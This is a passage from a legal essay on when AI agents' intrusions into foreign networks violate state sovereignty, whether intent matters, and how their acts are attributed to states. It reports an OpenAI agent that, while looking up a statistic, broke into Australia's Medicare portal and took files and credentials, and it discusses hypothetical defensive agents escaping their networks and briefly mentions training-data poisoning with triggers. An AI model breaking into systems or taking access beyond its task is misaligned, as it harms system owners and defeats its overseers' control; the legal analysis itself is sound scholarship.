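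The Dutch government generally endorses Rule 4 but acknowledges that its precise boundaries are unsettled. In its more detailed 2022 position, Canada considers the scope, scale and severity of disruption, including unintended consequences. It says several small operations can together violate sovereignty even if none would alone. Canada counts health care as an inherently governmental function and gives the example of an operation that endangers patients by blocking access to their records. It also states that cyber espionage does not breach territorial sovereignty.

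New Zealand took a similar view in 2020, requiring significant harmful effects and rejecting the idea that every unauthorised intrusion is a violation. Other governments define violations more broadly. Sweden considers that altering data may violate sovereignty even without physical harm. Poland's examples of violations include the theft of data belonging to public bodies, which could cover an intrusion that damages nothing.

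The European Union's common declaration of November 2024 is a weak guide to when any one member considers entering a foreign network a violation of sovereignty. France and Germany both accepted it, although their national positions set different thresholds. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* reports that ten NATO members have no other published position.

The same article summarises a 2026 paper by Agnes Kasper, head of the CCDCOE's law branch, and Karine Veersalu. They found that most NATO members would likely treat substantial harm, such as physical damage or injury, as a breach of sovereignty, but not negligible effects. Whether cases in between count as breaches depends on their scope, scale, impact and severity.

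### Australia's position

Australia first published its views in 2017, added to them in 2019 and combined the two texts in 2020. The passage on sovereignty in the CCDCOE's *National position of Australia (2020)* is a single sentence, which states that to the extent that a state has sovereignty over objects and activities in its territory, it also has responsibilities to ensure that they are not used to harm others. The passage does not address whether another state violates Australia's sovereignty by entering an Australian network.

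Australia holds that the UN Charter applies in full online, and judges whether an operation is a use of force by its scale and effects. It reads the rule of non-intervention as prohibiting coercive means that effectively deprive a state of control over inherently sovereign matters. Its examples are manipulating an election result, intervening in the fundamental operation of parliament and undermining the stability of the financial system. A state that suffers a wrongful act may be entitled to compensation or guarantees that it won't happen again, but Australia leaves open whether intrusion alone is a wrongful act.

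Australia's foreign ministry wrote *Case studies on the application of international law in cyberspace* for UN discussions. In one case, a state's defence department tries to stop another country's tax reforms by disabling a government website and the tax office's systems. Germany or Canada could analyse this as a violation of sovereignty. Australia analyses it only as a possible intervention, and adds that the answer would depend on matters such as the economic damage. The ministry warns that the cases are not a comprehensive account of the law, so the omission does not prove that Australia rejects a sovereignty rule.

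At a UN meeting on 22 July 2026, before the Australian government knew about the Medicare intrusion, an Australian official welcomed agreement among states on how the principle of sovereignty applies. The *Australian Statement on International Law* (2026), from Australia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations, doesn't give a threshold for when entering a foreign network violates sovereignty either.

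Alliance politics doesn't fully explain Australia's caution. *On the Politics and Ideologies of the Sovereignty Discourse in Cyberspace* puts the United States and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance in one camp and China, Russia and Iran in another. But Canada and New Zealand, which belong to the Five Eyes along with Australia, accept sovereignty as a rule, so Australia could do the same and still agree with some of its closest partners.

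### Newer positions and the next Tallinn Manual

Several governments have published positions recently, including Thailand, South Korea and New Zealand. Belgium published one in 2025 and Slovenia in 2026, and Estonia has signalled that it will revise its own. The UN working group on the subject ended in July 2025, and its permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, held its first plenary session in July 2026.

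A third edition of the Tallinn Manual is planned. According to the University of Reading, the CCDCOE has committed to host the revision, and Michael Schmitt will direct it again. The new experts will have far more national positions to work from than their predecessors had in 2017. Governments still cite the 2017 edition, which leaves open whether operations with lesser effects violate sovereignty. That question will be hard to settle, because the African Union has since rejected any minimum threshold while Canada and Germany have insisted on one.

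### A state agency in the Medicare portal

Chatham House, a British research institute, suggests that states may agree more easily on practical examples than on whether sovereignty is a rule or a principle. The Medicare intrusion is a useful test of this suggestion.

Suppose a foreign government's statistics office, which is a state organ, had run the same agent on the same task with the same result. The agent got in, wrote a small test file, and took internal files and credentials, but the portal kept working and the agent touched no patient's record.

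Under the African Union's position, the office violates Australia's sovereignty when the agent gets in, even though the statistics were harmless and the test file was small. France would very probably agree, though its use of "may" leaves some doubt, and China would agree if unauthorised penetration is enough under its position. The agent's failed attempts on the Institute of Health and Welfare would fall outside the African Union's rule, because the rule covers access and they did not obtain it.

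Germany, the Netherlands and Canada would probably find no violation. No one has reported any damage or need to replace equipment, and a small test file is much less serious than having to reinstall an operating system, which Canada considers too minor to count. Whether the agent interfered with government functions is a closer question, because Canada lists health care as one and a state agency runs the portal, but the agent did not interrupt the service or stop officials from doing their work. Stolen credentials could make later interference easier, but that would have to be judged separately. Poland might find a violation because the agent took data from a public body.

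Britain would find no violation, because the only rule it recognises here is non-intervention, which requires coercion, and nobody coerced Australia. The United States would very likely reach the same result because the effects were minimal. Australia has published no test that it could apply or cite. It could still protest that the office had violated its sovereignty, and the protest would be evidence of Australia's view.

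If the agent had instead kept the systems that pay Medicare benefits encrypted for several weeks, more governments would probably call it a violation. The Czech Republic gives a very similar example of a violation, in which ransomware on government computers significantly delays pensions. Canada, Norway, Germany, France and the African Union would very likely agree. Even Britain might find an unlawful intervention if the operation coercively restricted essential medical services. Chatham House's suggestion works well for this hypothetical case but poorly for what the agent actually did. Governments reach similar conclusions when the harm is serious, but they disagree about intrusions that leave a service running.

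The location of the server could complicate both versions. Governments increasingly keep their data on commercial cloud services, and Israel has asked whether a state has a sovereign interest in data stored abroad. If the portal ran on a machine in Singapore, it would seem that Singapore, not Australia, could complain under a rule that protects infrastructure by territory. Australia could still argue that the operation interfered with its governmental functions, but only if some interference had occurred.

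### The six acts under each position

The table below assumes that a state organ uses an agent to carry out each act on a target in another country. The answers are inferred from the published positions, since few governments have discussed acts as minor as the first three. Russia and Australia are missing because neither has published a clear enough test.

| Act | African Union and France | Germany, the Netherlands and Canada | United States | United Kingdom | China |
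|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a public page | No | No | No | No | No |
| Ignoring a site's refusal of bots | Unclear | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Scanning for flaws | Unclear | No, unless the scan disrupts the system | No | No | Probably not |
| Logging in with a user's credentials | Yes if stolen; unclear if the user agreed | Not by itself | Not by itself | No | Probably if stolen |
| Getting past an access control | Yes, though France's wording is less firm | Not by itself | Not by itself | No | Probably |
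| Altering data or disrupting a system | Yes | Only if the effect is serious enough | Possibly, if the effect is serious | Only if it coerces the state | Yes |

The unclear answers mostly come from the word "unauthorised", which the African Union does not define. Between states, the consent that matters usually comes from the territory's government. But no government approves each foreign visit to a public website, and the African Union can't mean that opening a ferry timetable is unlawful. The more sensible reading is that whoever controls the system can authorise access to it.

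That reading still doesn't settle the cases of the bot notice and the login. A site owner may consider that a notice withdraws permission, even though the server still sends the page to anyone who requests it. A user who hands over a password has agreed to the access, but the owner may have forbidden automated access. If either refusal made the visit "unauthorised" in the African sense, a private website's terms could determine whether a foreign state had violated international law, which governments are unlikely to want.

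A scanner sends requests and studies the replies, often without entering a system, so it has arguably not obtained access. France's reference to "any effects" on its territory is broader. Taken literally, it would cover a scan, which uses a little of a server's time, but it would also cover almost all other internet traffic, so France probably means more substantial effects.

### Do states' interests in AI lower the threshold?

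Kurosaki argues that AI is pushing governments towards the African Union's position. His main evidence is how governments now describe their own AI systems. Britain calls its AI computing infrastructure "critical strategic assets". The Biden administration put export controls on advanced model weights in its last months, though the next administration rescinded them in May 2025. The United States launched the Pax Silica initiative in December 2025. Its declaration commits the 24 signatories, including Britain and Australia, to protecting sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control".

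The main threats to these assets cause few of the effects that Germany or Canada looks for. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original working. An attacker can corrupt training data so that a model misbehaves only when a trigger appears. Kurosaki cites research in which $60 would have been enough to poison parts of the datasets behind major models. The damage might not show for months or years, and a state that has to prove an effect might never be able to. If unauthorised access is itself the violation, the state has a legal complaint from the moment of entry.

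Kurosaki concludes from this that customary law appears to be moving towards the low threshold and that AI may speed this up. He argues that American policy treats AI assets as protected, while the American legal position gives little basis for calling their theft unlawful, but he does not urge the United States to adopt the low threshold.

The gap Kurosaki describes is real, but it is weaker evidence that the law is changing. A government can protect its models with export controls, criminal law and better security without taking a view on sovereignty or on whether international law already forbids other states to steal them. Kurosaki accepts that domestic legislation is not, by itself, evidence of what a state believes international law requires.

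States also have reasons to oppose a low threshold for violations of sovereignty. As foreign AI models become more valuable, so does the ability to spy on them, and the states with the most to protect include those with the most capable intelligence services. If a state runs thousands of agents and some stray into foreign systems, as OpenAI's did, each entry could be a violation under a low threshold.

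One objection to a rule making all unauthorised access unlawful is that states constantly hack each other. Kurosaki has a good answer, which is that a state does not weaken a rule by breaking it if it denies or excuses its conduct, as the International Court of Justice reasoned in *Nicaragua*. China has denied stealing the records of more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management in 2015, and Russia has denied the SolarWinds intrusion. But the United States said openly in 2016 that collecting intelligence abroad is not unlawful in itself, and this claim about what states may lawfully do counts against the rule.

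Kasper and Veersalu's findings also weigh against Kurosaki's conclusion. As of early 2026, most NATO members still held that negligible effects do not violate sovereignty. The United States opposed a dedicated group on international law within the Global Mechanism, which suggests it will not seek a stronger rule there soon. The low threshold has broad support, especially in Africa, and custom does not depend only on the views of powerful states. But it also depends on consistent practice by the states most affected, which include the main cyber powers. If Washington or London publicly called the theft of model weights a violation of sovereignty, that would be much stronger evidence for Kurosaki's argument than any of the policies he cites.

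## Does it matter that nobody intended the intrusion?

Whether intent matters depends on the rule. On the prevailing view, a state can violate another state's sovereignty unintentionally when its agent strays into a foreign network, but unlawful intervention in another state's affairs requires intent.

In *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (2026), on the blog of the European Journal of International Law, Tsvetelina van Benthem worries that a state using AI could harm another state's sovereignty without wanting to, knowing it or having a reliable way to predict it. The incidents she lists, including those at Hugging Face and in Australia, involved companies' agents, but she thinks states' agents could soon cause similar ones. In her example, an AI model that a state uses for its own defence mounts an operation against another state without the knowledge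 of the people who deployed it. This raises the question of whether the rules protecting sovereignty have a mental element, meaning a requirement about what the state's officials intended or knew.

### No general requirement of fault

Under the Articles on State Responsibility, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Neither condition mentions intent or negligence. The International Law Commission's commentary explains that the articles contain no general rule about fault and no presumption for or against it, so whether a breach requires fault depends on the obligation.

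The ban on genocide is the commentary's example of an obligation that requires intent. Killing members of a group is genocide only if the killers intend to destroy the group, in whole or in part. If an obligation has no mental element, the Commission considers only what the state did.

The articles contain one defence for accidents, force majeure. It applies when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond a state's control makes it materially impossible for the state to meet its obligation, as when a storm blows a military aircraft into foreign airspace. But the defence fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation or if the state had accepted the risk, and a government that started an agent and gave it internet access would find it hard to deny either.

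### Sovereignty

In *Autonomous cyber capabilities and the international law of sovereignty and intervention* (2020), Schmitt, who directed the 2017 Tallinn Manual, argues that autonomy changes very little. He considers software autonomous if it can do a task without real-time interaction with a human operator, which includes AI agents but also much simpler programs. He reasons that people write the software and, more importantly, decide to use it. If that decision is attributable to a state, the state can't avoid responsibility by pointing out that no person chose the software's steps.

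The harder case is one in which officials meant to run the software but not to cause harm. Schmitt imagines a state that uses autonomous software to map a computer system in another country, wanting only information, but the software unexpectedly damages the system. In his view, this violates the other country's sovereignty if the damage is serious enough, even if it was unforeseeable, because the rule has no mental element.

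The Tallinn Manual says that unintended consequences can violate sovereignty. Haataja (2024) agrees in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre. Schmitt directed the manual and Haataja relies on it, so these are not three independent opinions. Canada's position is better evidence because it comes from a government, and it includes unintended consequences among the relevant effects. The African Union's phrase "any unauthorized access" also seems to cover accidental access.

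A state might still plead a mistake of fact, such as its agent taking a foreign server for one of its own. The law on such mistakes is unsettled. As Schmitt reports, an honest and reasonable mistake can excuse a state under human rights law and the law of armed conflict. The Tallinn experts thought it could also excuse force used in mistaken self-defence, although the International Court of Justice seemed to disagree in the *Oil Platforms* case (2003). The International Law Commission says a state takes countermeasures at its own risk, and most of the Tallinn experts agreed.

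Schmitt would not let a mistake excuse a violation of sovereignty. A state owes reparation only for a wrongful act, so if the mistake were an excuse, the victim would bear the loss from somebody else's error. He adds that the less control a state has over an operation, the more reasonable it is for the state to bear the risk. This is his best argument, and it applies more strongly to today's agents than to the software of 2020. If governments could avoid liability by supervising their agents less, they would have an incentive to do so.

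But Schmitt's examples start with a state that has decided to act against a foreign system. A statistics office that asks an agent for a spending figure has made no such decision. The office could argue that it only ran a web search and neither ordered nor expected the break-in. That argument probably fails, because a rule without a mental element depends on what the state's agent did abroad, not on the task it was given. Still, rejecting the argument takes Schmitt's reasoning further than his own examples do.

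Lawyers also disagree about whether AI leaves the law unchanged. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) describes a November 2025 workshop that was mostly about armed conflict. Some participants thought that AI changes the degree of cyber operations but not their kind, so existing rules are generally sufficient. Others thought the technology was changing too fast for lawyers to be sure. The participants agreed that AI creates practical difficulties, since the effects of a program that rewrites its own code are harder to foresee. Schmitt calls such uncertainties "dilemmas of fact, not law", so he would accept this point.

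### Non-intervention

The definition of unlawful intervention comes from *Nicaragua*, a decision of the International Court of Justice. An intervention is unlawful if it uses coercion and concerns matters that a state is entitled to decide freely, such as its political and economic system or its foreign policy. The court called coercion the "very essence" of prohibited intervention but did not define it in general terms. Its clearest examples were military action and support for armed groups in another state.

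In 2019, the Dutch government suggested defining coercion as compelling a state to do or refrain from something against its own choice, with the aim of changing the state's behaviour. Influence is not enough. According to Schmitt, altering the vote count in an election is coercive because it takes away the voters' choice, while disinformation is not necessarily coercive because they can still choose.

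Most commentators infer from this link between pressure and policy that intervention requires intent. Schmitt gives the example of a state that secretly locks the computers of another country's only international port and demands a ransom. The state has intervened if it wants to force the country to send its trade through the attacker's ports, but not if it only wants money, even though the damage may be identical.

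There is no such purpose when an agent is trying to answer a test question. OpenAI's agent was looking for a figure on medicine spending, and nobody was trying to make Australia change its health policy. The same would have been true if a government statistics office had run the agent. Even serious disruption would not change this. Schmitt describes a state whose autonomous software steals vaccine research during a pandemic. The laboratories discover the theft and shut down to check their data, which delays the vaccine. On his account of intent, this is not an intervention, because the state intended only to get the research.

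Only the state's intention counts, since the law does not treat an agent as an actor with intentions of its own. The state's overall aim matters more than the technical details. Haataja illustrates this with Stuxnet, malicious software that the United States and Israel reportedly developed. It damaged about 1,000 centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme and spread to computers in other countries, where it did no damage. If it had disrupted enrichment in those countries too, Haataja would find an intervention against Iran, whose nuclear policy was the target, but not against the others. An AI version that reached the same goal in Iran by means its makers had not foreseen would still have been an intervention.

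The answer is less clear when officials choose the goal and the agent chooses coercion. Suppose a trade ministry tells an agent to get a neighbour's tariff lifted, expecting it to draft letters, but the agent locks the neighbour's customs computers. The ministry wanted a change of policy but did not intend to compel it. On Haataja's account, this is probably not an intervention unless the ministry told the agent to use any means necessary.

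A broader definition of coercion could weaken the need for intent. A minority of the Tallinn experts thought an act was coercive if it had the effect of depriving a state of control over a protected matter, and Australia's definition uses similar words. If the effect alone were enough, an agent that accidentally stopped an election count would have coerced the state holding the election. Haataja describes this definition but still treats intent as necessary.

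The intent requirement matters most for Britain, which does not recognise a separate sovereignty rule for cyberspace. Suppose a foreign government's agent accidentally stopped a British election count. Most other governments in Britain's place could call this a violation of sovereignty, but Britain would have to abandon its position to do so. Nor would it be an intervention, because it was not intended. Unless the damage amounted to a use of force, Britain would probably have no legal complaint about the operation itself.

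### Espionage

The common view is that no general rule of international law forbids a state from spying on another in peacetime, although the way it spies may break some other rule. Schmitt and Haataja both take this view, though Schmitt acknowledges that some scholars dispute it. According to Canada, a spy agency that copies files from a foreign ministry and leaves the system running has done nothing unlawful. If its software destroys the ministry's computers in the process, the destruction violates sovereignty even though the spying did not. Under the African Union's rule, the unauthorised entry is unlawful whatever the spies do next.

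Copying files by accident should usually have the same legal result as copying them on purpose. If international law does not forbid a state from taking the files deliberately, it is hard to see why it would forbid taking them by mistake. If the entry itself is the violation, an innocent purpose does not make it lawful.

There could be one exception. Some defences of spying hold that states tolerate conduct that would otherwise violate sovereignty because its purpose is to gather intelligence. An agent that copies files while looking for something else does not have that purpose, so accidental copying would have less protection than deliberate espionage. Few governments would want that result, which is a reason to prefer the simpler explanation that no rule forbids copying alone.

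Officials' later conduct could matter more than how the agent got the files. The agent in the Medicare portal retrieved credentials, according to OpenAI's apology. If a government's agent had done this and an intelligence officer later used the credentials to log in, the second entry would be deliberate. If the government instead deleted the material and promptly told Australia, its claim of an accident would be much easier to believe, though this would not undo the first entry.

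### Foreseeability instead of intent

Some lawyers want a middle course, in which a state is responsible for harm it should have foreseen, even if it did not intend that harm. Buchan (2026) makes the fullest case for this in *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force*. The article is about force, not sovereignty, so its argument applies to lesser intrusions only by analogy.

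Buchan reports that most scholars think a use of force must be intentional to be unlawful, while Haataja reports that the general view does not require intent. Both agree that the law should not require it. One of Buchan's examples is the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, when an American aircraft hit the building because of an outdated map. China called the bombing a blatant breach of international law "whether deliberate or not". This gives their position some support but is not conclusive, because China did not expressly cite the ban on force.

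Recent statements about cyber operations are better evidence. Australia and New Zealand consider the "intended or reasonably expected" effects of an operation when they judge whether it is a use of force, and the African Union refers to expected effects. Under the Australian and New Zealand wording, a reasonably expected effect can count even if nobody intended it.

Buchan would require causation instead of intent. First, the harm must be something that would not have happened without the state's conduct, which is normally easy to show if the state launched the agent. Second, a reasonable state in the same position must have been able to foresee the harm. For example, if a surveillance drone crashes in another country during a storm and injures people, the state that launched it would be responsible if the storm was forecast, but not if it was a freak storm.

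Buchan argues that under this approach, if a state deploys an AI system without enough testing to predict its behaviour, almost anything the system does is reasonably foreseeable. He also considers software that a state programs to copy data secretly but that decides by itself to delete data or shut down networks, though as far as he understood, the technology was not yet that advanced. That caveat is now largely out of date, since in 2026 OpenAI's agent broke into a government portal when its task was to look up a statistic. A government that now gives a similar agent open access to the internet could hardly claim that a break-in was unforeseeable.

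Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, supports the same shift for a practical reason. The inner workings of AI systems are often opaque even to their designers, so the intention a court looks for behind a particular step may not exist. A court can more easily examine effects and foreseeability. Under this approach, a state that deploys a system without adequate testing, safeguards or supervision would be responsible for the harm that predictably follows.

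The main objection is that this turns a prohibition on causing a certain result into a duty of care, which requires a state only to take reasonable steps to avoid that result. If the state has taken those steps, the victim bears the loss.

Buchan replies that foreseeability is different from negligence. A state that took every reasonable precaution would still be responsible if a reasonable state would have foreseen that the harm would occur. In his example, a state secretly plants an AI-based virus in a nuclear facility's offline network. If a technician accidentally releases the virus and it causes harm elsewhere, the state is responsible despite its precautions, because it is well known that such software can escape.

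The reply works for that example but less well for some of Buchan's others. If an outsider tricks an AI system into attacking the wrong target, he would excuse the state that deployed it, provided the system had passed thorough testing to industry standards and had resisted such tricks before. In that case careful preparation makes the harm unforeseeable, and the test works much like a duty of care. Marques's reference to adequate safeguards has the same effect.

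A duty of care might be acceptable for some rules. Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that the law on resorting to force already requires states to act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way, although it barely defines these requirements. But the government statements that Buchan cites are also about force, so they do not show that states accept foreseeability as a limit on responsibility for violating sovereignty. Schmitt rejects such a limit. The two approaches give different results only when a well-tested agent does something that nobody had reason to expect. Such cases will become rarer as governments learn more about how agents go wrong.

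### A defensive agent in a third country

Van Benthem's example of a defensive system combines most of these problems. Haataja analyses a similar one, an imaginary AI system called Chaos that protects a state's networks and can pursue attackers abroad. The idea comes from Mayhem, which won a 2016 competition run by the US military's research agency. Programs in the competition defended their own software and attacked their rivals' without human help. Haataja considers such systems riskier than most offensive software because a defensive agent has to respond to whoever attacks, while the designers of an offensive tool usually know its target in advance.

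Suppose a Finnish government agency runs a defensive agent with orders to block intrusions and record them. Hackers in another country attack through a server they rented in Canada. Nobody told the agent to leave the Finnish network, but it breaks into the Canadian server, copies its logs and deletes the hackers' tools. A clinic uses the same server, and the deletion shuts down its patient records for two days. Assume the agent's acts count as Finland's.

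Copying the logs probably doesn't break any rule. Haataja thinks few states would object to an agent that only traced an attack, and Canada does not consider cyber espionage a breach of territorial sovereignty. That could change if Finnish police were using the agent to collect evidence. Schmitt says law enforcement in another state without its consent violates sovereignty even if it does no damage, though Canada would allow remote activity with negligible effects in that state.

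The outage is more serious, because it resembles Canada's own example of an operation that blocks access to patient records. If the two days without records put patients at risk, Canada could reasonably say that Finland had violated its sovereignty. Finland could not defend itself by saying that it never meant to touch the clinic or, on Schmitt's view, that the agent mistook the server for the hackers' own. Even if Finland had a right to act against the state behind the hackers, that right would not excuse harm to Canada.

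Under Buchan's test, much would depend on how the agency had set up the agent. If the agent had tools that could reach computers outside the Finnish network, its pursuit of an attacker was foreseeable. Finland would have a better case if the agency had tested the agent thoroughly and confined it to the Finnish network, but an unknown flaw had let the agent out. Yet Buchan also says that requiring intent or negligence could wrongly let a state escape responsibility when a passive defence system malfunctions and attacks computers abroad. His test would have to treat some malfunctions as foreseeable to avoid the same result.

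Finland has not intervened in Canada's affairs, because it was not trying to change any Canadian decision. The outage is also very unlikely to count as a use of force unless patients were seriously harmed.

If the server had been in Kenya, the African Union's rule would make Finland responsible from the moment the agent got in, even if the clinic had noticed nothing. If it had been in Britain, the British government's published view of the law would give it no basis for demanding reparation from Finland, because the agent coerced nobody.

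## When does an agent's act count as the act of a state?

An AI agent's act counts as the act of a state if a state body ran the agent, or if the people who ran it were exercising public powers or following a state's orders. A government can also adopt the act as its own afterwards. The agent's autonomy matters little here, because attribution depends on the people and bodies behind the agent.

A government agency ran the Finnish defensive agent, so attributing its acts to Finland was easy. Most of the agents that strayed in 2026 belonged to private companies, whose acts are not normally attributed to a state. The rules on attribution are in Articles 4 to 11 of the Articles on State Responsibility, officially *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (United Nations, 2001). Haataja applied them to autonomous software in a chapter of *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under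 International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021) and found that autonomy creates no attribution problems that ordinary cyber operations don't already have.

### State bodies (Article 4)

Under Article 4, the conduct of a state organ counts as the conduct of the state. Organs include any person or body with that status under the state's own law, whatever its function or rank. Armies, intelligence services, courts, town councils and statistics offices all qualify. A body without that status can still count as an organ if it depends completely on the state and is merely its instrument. The International Court of Justice confirmed this in *Bosnian Genocide* (2007), a case about Serbia's responsibility for the Srebrenica massacre.

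A state that relies on Article 4 must show that another state's organ ran the agent in an official capacity, but not that any official approved the agent's individual steps. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) states that when a military cyber command fields an autonomous system, attribution does not depend on who or what carried out the action.

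Boutin is more cautious in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*. She argues that attribution always requires human conduct, and that the operator of a highly autonomous system may have too little influence on events for their actions to count. For example, the operator of an air-defence system in automatic mode can abort an attack but has very little time or information to decide whether to do so. She would base attribution on the decision to deploy the system and on the limits its commanders set. For a browser agent in a statistics office, the relevant conduct might be a manager's decision to give it open internet access, even if the employee who typed the question did nothing wrong.

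Boutin's argument assumes a causal link between somebody's conduct and the breach. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, denies that attribution needs one. She considers it enough that a commander, who is a state organ, decided to use the weapon. The International Law Commission's commentary supports her, since it distinguishes attribution from factual causation. The disagreement will rarely affect the result, because somebody in government will nearly always have decided to run the agent.

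Pacholska makes a separate proposal for weapons that can change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework. No such weapons existed when she wrote. If one passes its legal review and then malfunctions, she thinks it unfair for the state's responsibility to depend on whether the commander did something wrong. She would treat the weapon as an agent of the state, much like an official, which would make the state directly responsible. This would be new law. International law has no general rule that makes states responsible for their objects, only special rules for a few things such as satellites.

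### Private bodies with public powers (Article 5)

Article 5 covers people and bodies that are not state organs but are empowered by the state's law to exercise governmental authority, such as airlines with immigration powers or companies that run prisons. Their acts count as the state's only if they were using that authority at the time. A railway company with its own police force acts for the state when its police make an arrest, but not when it sells tickets.

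Under the Tallinn Manual, a private company's offensive cyber operation against another state would count as an act of the state whose law authorises it. Haataja imagines such a company using software that learns from earlier attacks, causes more damage than intended and spreads to other countries. The state is responsible for all of this if the company was acting in its official role, but not if the company adds ransomware to make money for itself.

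A licence alone does not make conduct an act of the state. According to the Commission's commentary, the law must specifically authorise the conduct as an exercise of public authority, not merely permit it. If a legislature only lifted the criminal penalties for companies that hack back at their attackers, a company that hacked back would be acting for itself.

### Acting beyond instructions (Article 7)

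Under Article 7, a state is responsible for the acts of an organ, or a body covered by Article 5, even if it exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, as long as it is acting in its official capacity. In the *Caire* case (1929), Mexican soldiers tried to extort money from a Frenchman, and later took him to their barracks and killed him. Mexico was responsible even if the men were disobeying orders, because they wore uniforms and used army barracks.

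The rule makes it very hard for a state to deny responsibility for an AI agent that acts unexpectedly. If a state is responsible for an officer who disobeys orders, it should also be responsible when software started by an officer does something unexpected. According to Haataja, responsibility depends on whether the official appeared to act with state authority in using the software, not on whether the software exceeded its instructions.

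The state escapes responsibility only if the official used the software for private purposes. Haataja gives the example of an official who alters Stuxnet to also disrupt a competitor of the official's family business. Even then, the victim would probably see only servers and tools that it associates with the state, the nearest online equivalent of a uniform.

The treaty text proposed in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) could unintentionally weaken this rule. It is meant to stop states from escaping responsibility by pointing to a machine's autonomy, but it exempts a state if its system met a certain standard of human control and the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed parameters. Article 7 contains no such exemption, so a state whose agent acted outside its parameters could be better off under the treaty than it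 is now.

### Instructions, direction or control (Article 8)

States also use people who have no official status or public powers, such as hired hackers and volunteers. Article 8 attributes their conduct to a state if they were in fact acting on its instructions or under its direction or control, even if the work was not governmental.

Lawyers disagree about how specific the instructions must be. In *Bosnian Genocide*, the court required instructions for each operation in which violations occurred, but it did not say how broad an operation can be. James Crawford, who guided the articles to completion at the Commission, thought open-ended instructions could cover acts incidental to the task. This matters more with agents, because one instruction can start thousands of actions. If a ministry tells a company to disable a gang's servers, on Crawford's reading the instruction covers whichever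 of those servers the company's agent chooses. On a stricter reading, each intrusion might be a separate operation that needs its own instruction.

The main test for control comes from *Nicaragua*. The United States had supported the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government, and Nicaragua argued that their violations were American acts. The court required "effective control" over the particular operations in which the violations occurred. Financing, organising and equipping the contras, selecting targets and planning operations did not meet this test, because the contras could still have committed the violations without American control.

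In *Tadić* (1999), the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test, "overall control". Under this test, a state must help plan or coordinate an organised armed group's military activity, in addition to funding or equipping the group, but it need not control each operation. The tribunal was trying an individual and needed to know whether the war in Bosnia was international. In 2007 the International Court of Justice rejected the test for state responsibility because it would make states responsible for too much conduct they had not controlled. In its commentary, the Commission also prefers effective control, which remains the prevailing test.

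Suppose an intelligence service funds a disciplined group of hackers, supplies it with AI agents and helps plan its campaign for the year. The group then breaks into a foreign hospital on its own initiative. The break-in would be the state's act under the overall control test, if that test applies to hackers at all, but not under the effective control test.

According to the Tallinn experts, effective control includes the ability to start the activities that make up an operation and to order them to stop. Merely giving a group malware is not control. This distinction is harder to apply to agents, because an agent needs a model running somewhere. If the intelligence service hosts the model, it may be able to watch every intrusion and halt any of them. That is much more power than a supplier of ordinary malware usually has, but *Nicaragua* requires a state to have exercised control, so an unused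 power to halt intrusions would probably not be enough.

### A tool or something to be controlled?

Article 8 could also apply to the agent itself, as if the agent were a person working for the state. Pacholska reports that a few scholars think a state is responsible for fully autonomous machines only if it has direct and effective control over them. On that view, a government could defend itself by saying it had lost control of its agent, which would reward poor supervision.

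The better view is that an AI agent is a tool of whoever runs it, so Article 8 concerns only the state's control over those people. Malik and colleagues point out that the effective control test is meant for actors outside the state, and that applying it to a state's own system would make attribution needlessly harder. Boutin considers Article 8 a possible solution for very advanced AI but finds it problematic, because applying it would imply that the software is an independent agent with some standing of its own.

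Haataja also treats software as a tool, but considers what would happen if a state gave it legal personality. Haataja argues that the state would still be responsible, because people must create the software and give it a goal, and it can't act outside its programming. That last premise is less convincing now, because nobody writes out the steps of an agent built on a language model, and the Medicare break-in was not part of the agent's task. Such an agent literally never acts outside its programming, but we can infer very little from that about what anyone instructed it to do. Treating the agent as a tool avoids the problem, since a state is responsible for using a tool whether or not it works as intended.

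### Later adoption (Article 11)

Private conduct becomes a state's act under Article 11 if the state acknowledges and adopts it as its own. In 1979, militants seized the US embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice held that the occupation became an act of Iran once the country's leaders had approved it and decided to continue it.

A state must do more than approve of an act to adopt it as its own. Haataja cites the view that adoption must be explicit and come from the highest levels of government, so American officials' remarks to journalists about Stuxnet would not have qualified. A state can adopt some of a group's operations and not others.

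Article 11 applies in the same way when an agent carried out the act. If the US president had announced that the Medicare intrusion was an American operation and told OpenAI to keep the agent inside, the United States would have adopted the intrusion. It would not have done so if an American intelligence agency had merely received the stolen credentials from OpenAI. If the agency had used them to log in, that would have been a new act by a state organ, attributable to the United States under Article 4.

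### Five cases

Based on the public facts, the Medicare intrusion was not an act of the United States. OpenAI is a private company, testing its own model is not a governmental function, and there is no sign that American officials ordered or adopted the intrusion. It would have been an act of the state if a government body had been running the test. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, is part of a government department, so if an agent it was testing strayed into a foreign network, that would be Britain's act.

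If a government had hired a laboratory to run the test in a closed environment, attribution would be less certain. Article 7 does not cover people who act only under Article 8. For them, under the Commission's commentary, attribution depends on whether the unauthorised conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. Haataja's reasoning suggests that the escape would be incidental, because the agent was still pursuing its task. The government could reply that it had ordered a closed test, not an operation abroad.

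The simplest case is a military command's own agent. Its acts are the state's under Article 4, even if it attacks the wrong country. It does not matter that a private company built the model, just as it would not matter who made the command's aircraft.

Attribution is harder to decide when a contractor's agent exceeds its orders. If the law has given the contractor public powers, Article 7 applies and the state is responsible for what the contractor does in that role. If the contractor is only following instructions, the test is again whether the conduct was incidental to the mission. The Tallinn Manual gives the example of a company that uses a server in a third country because the planned one has become unavailable. Using that server is attributable to the state, but if the company also steals a business rival's data from it, the theft is not.

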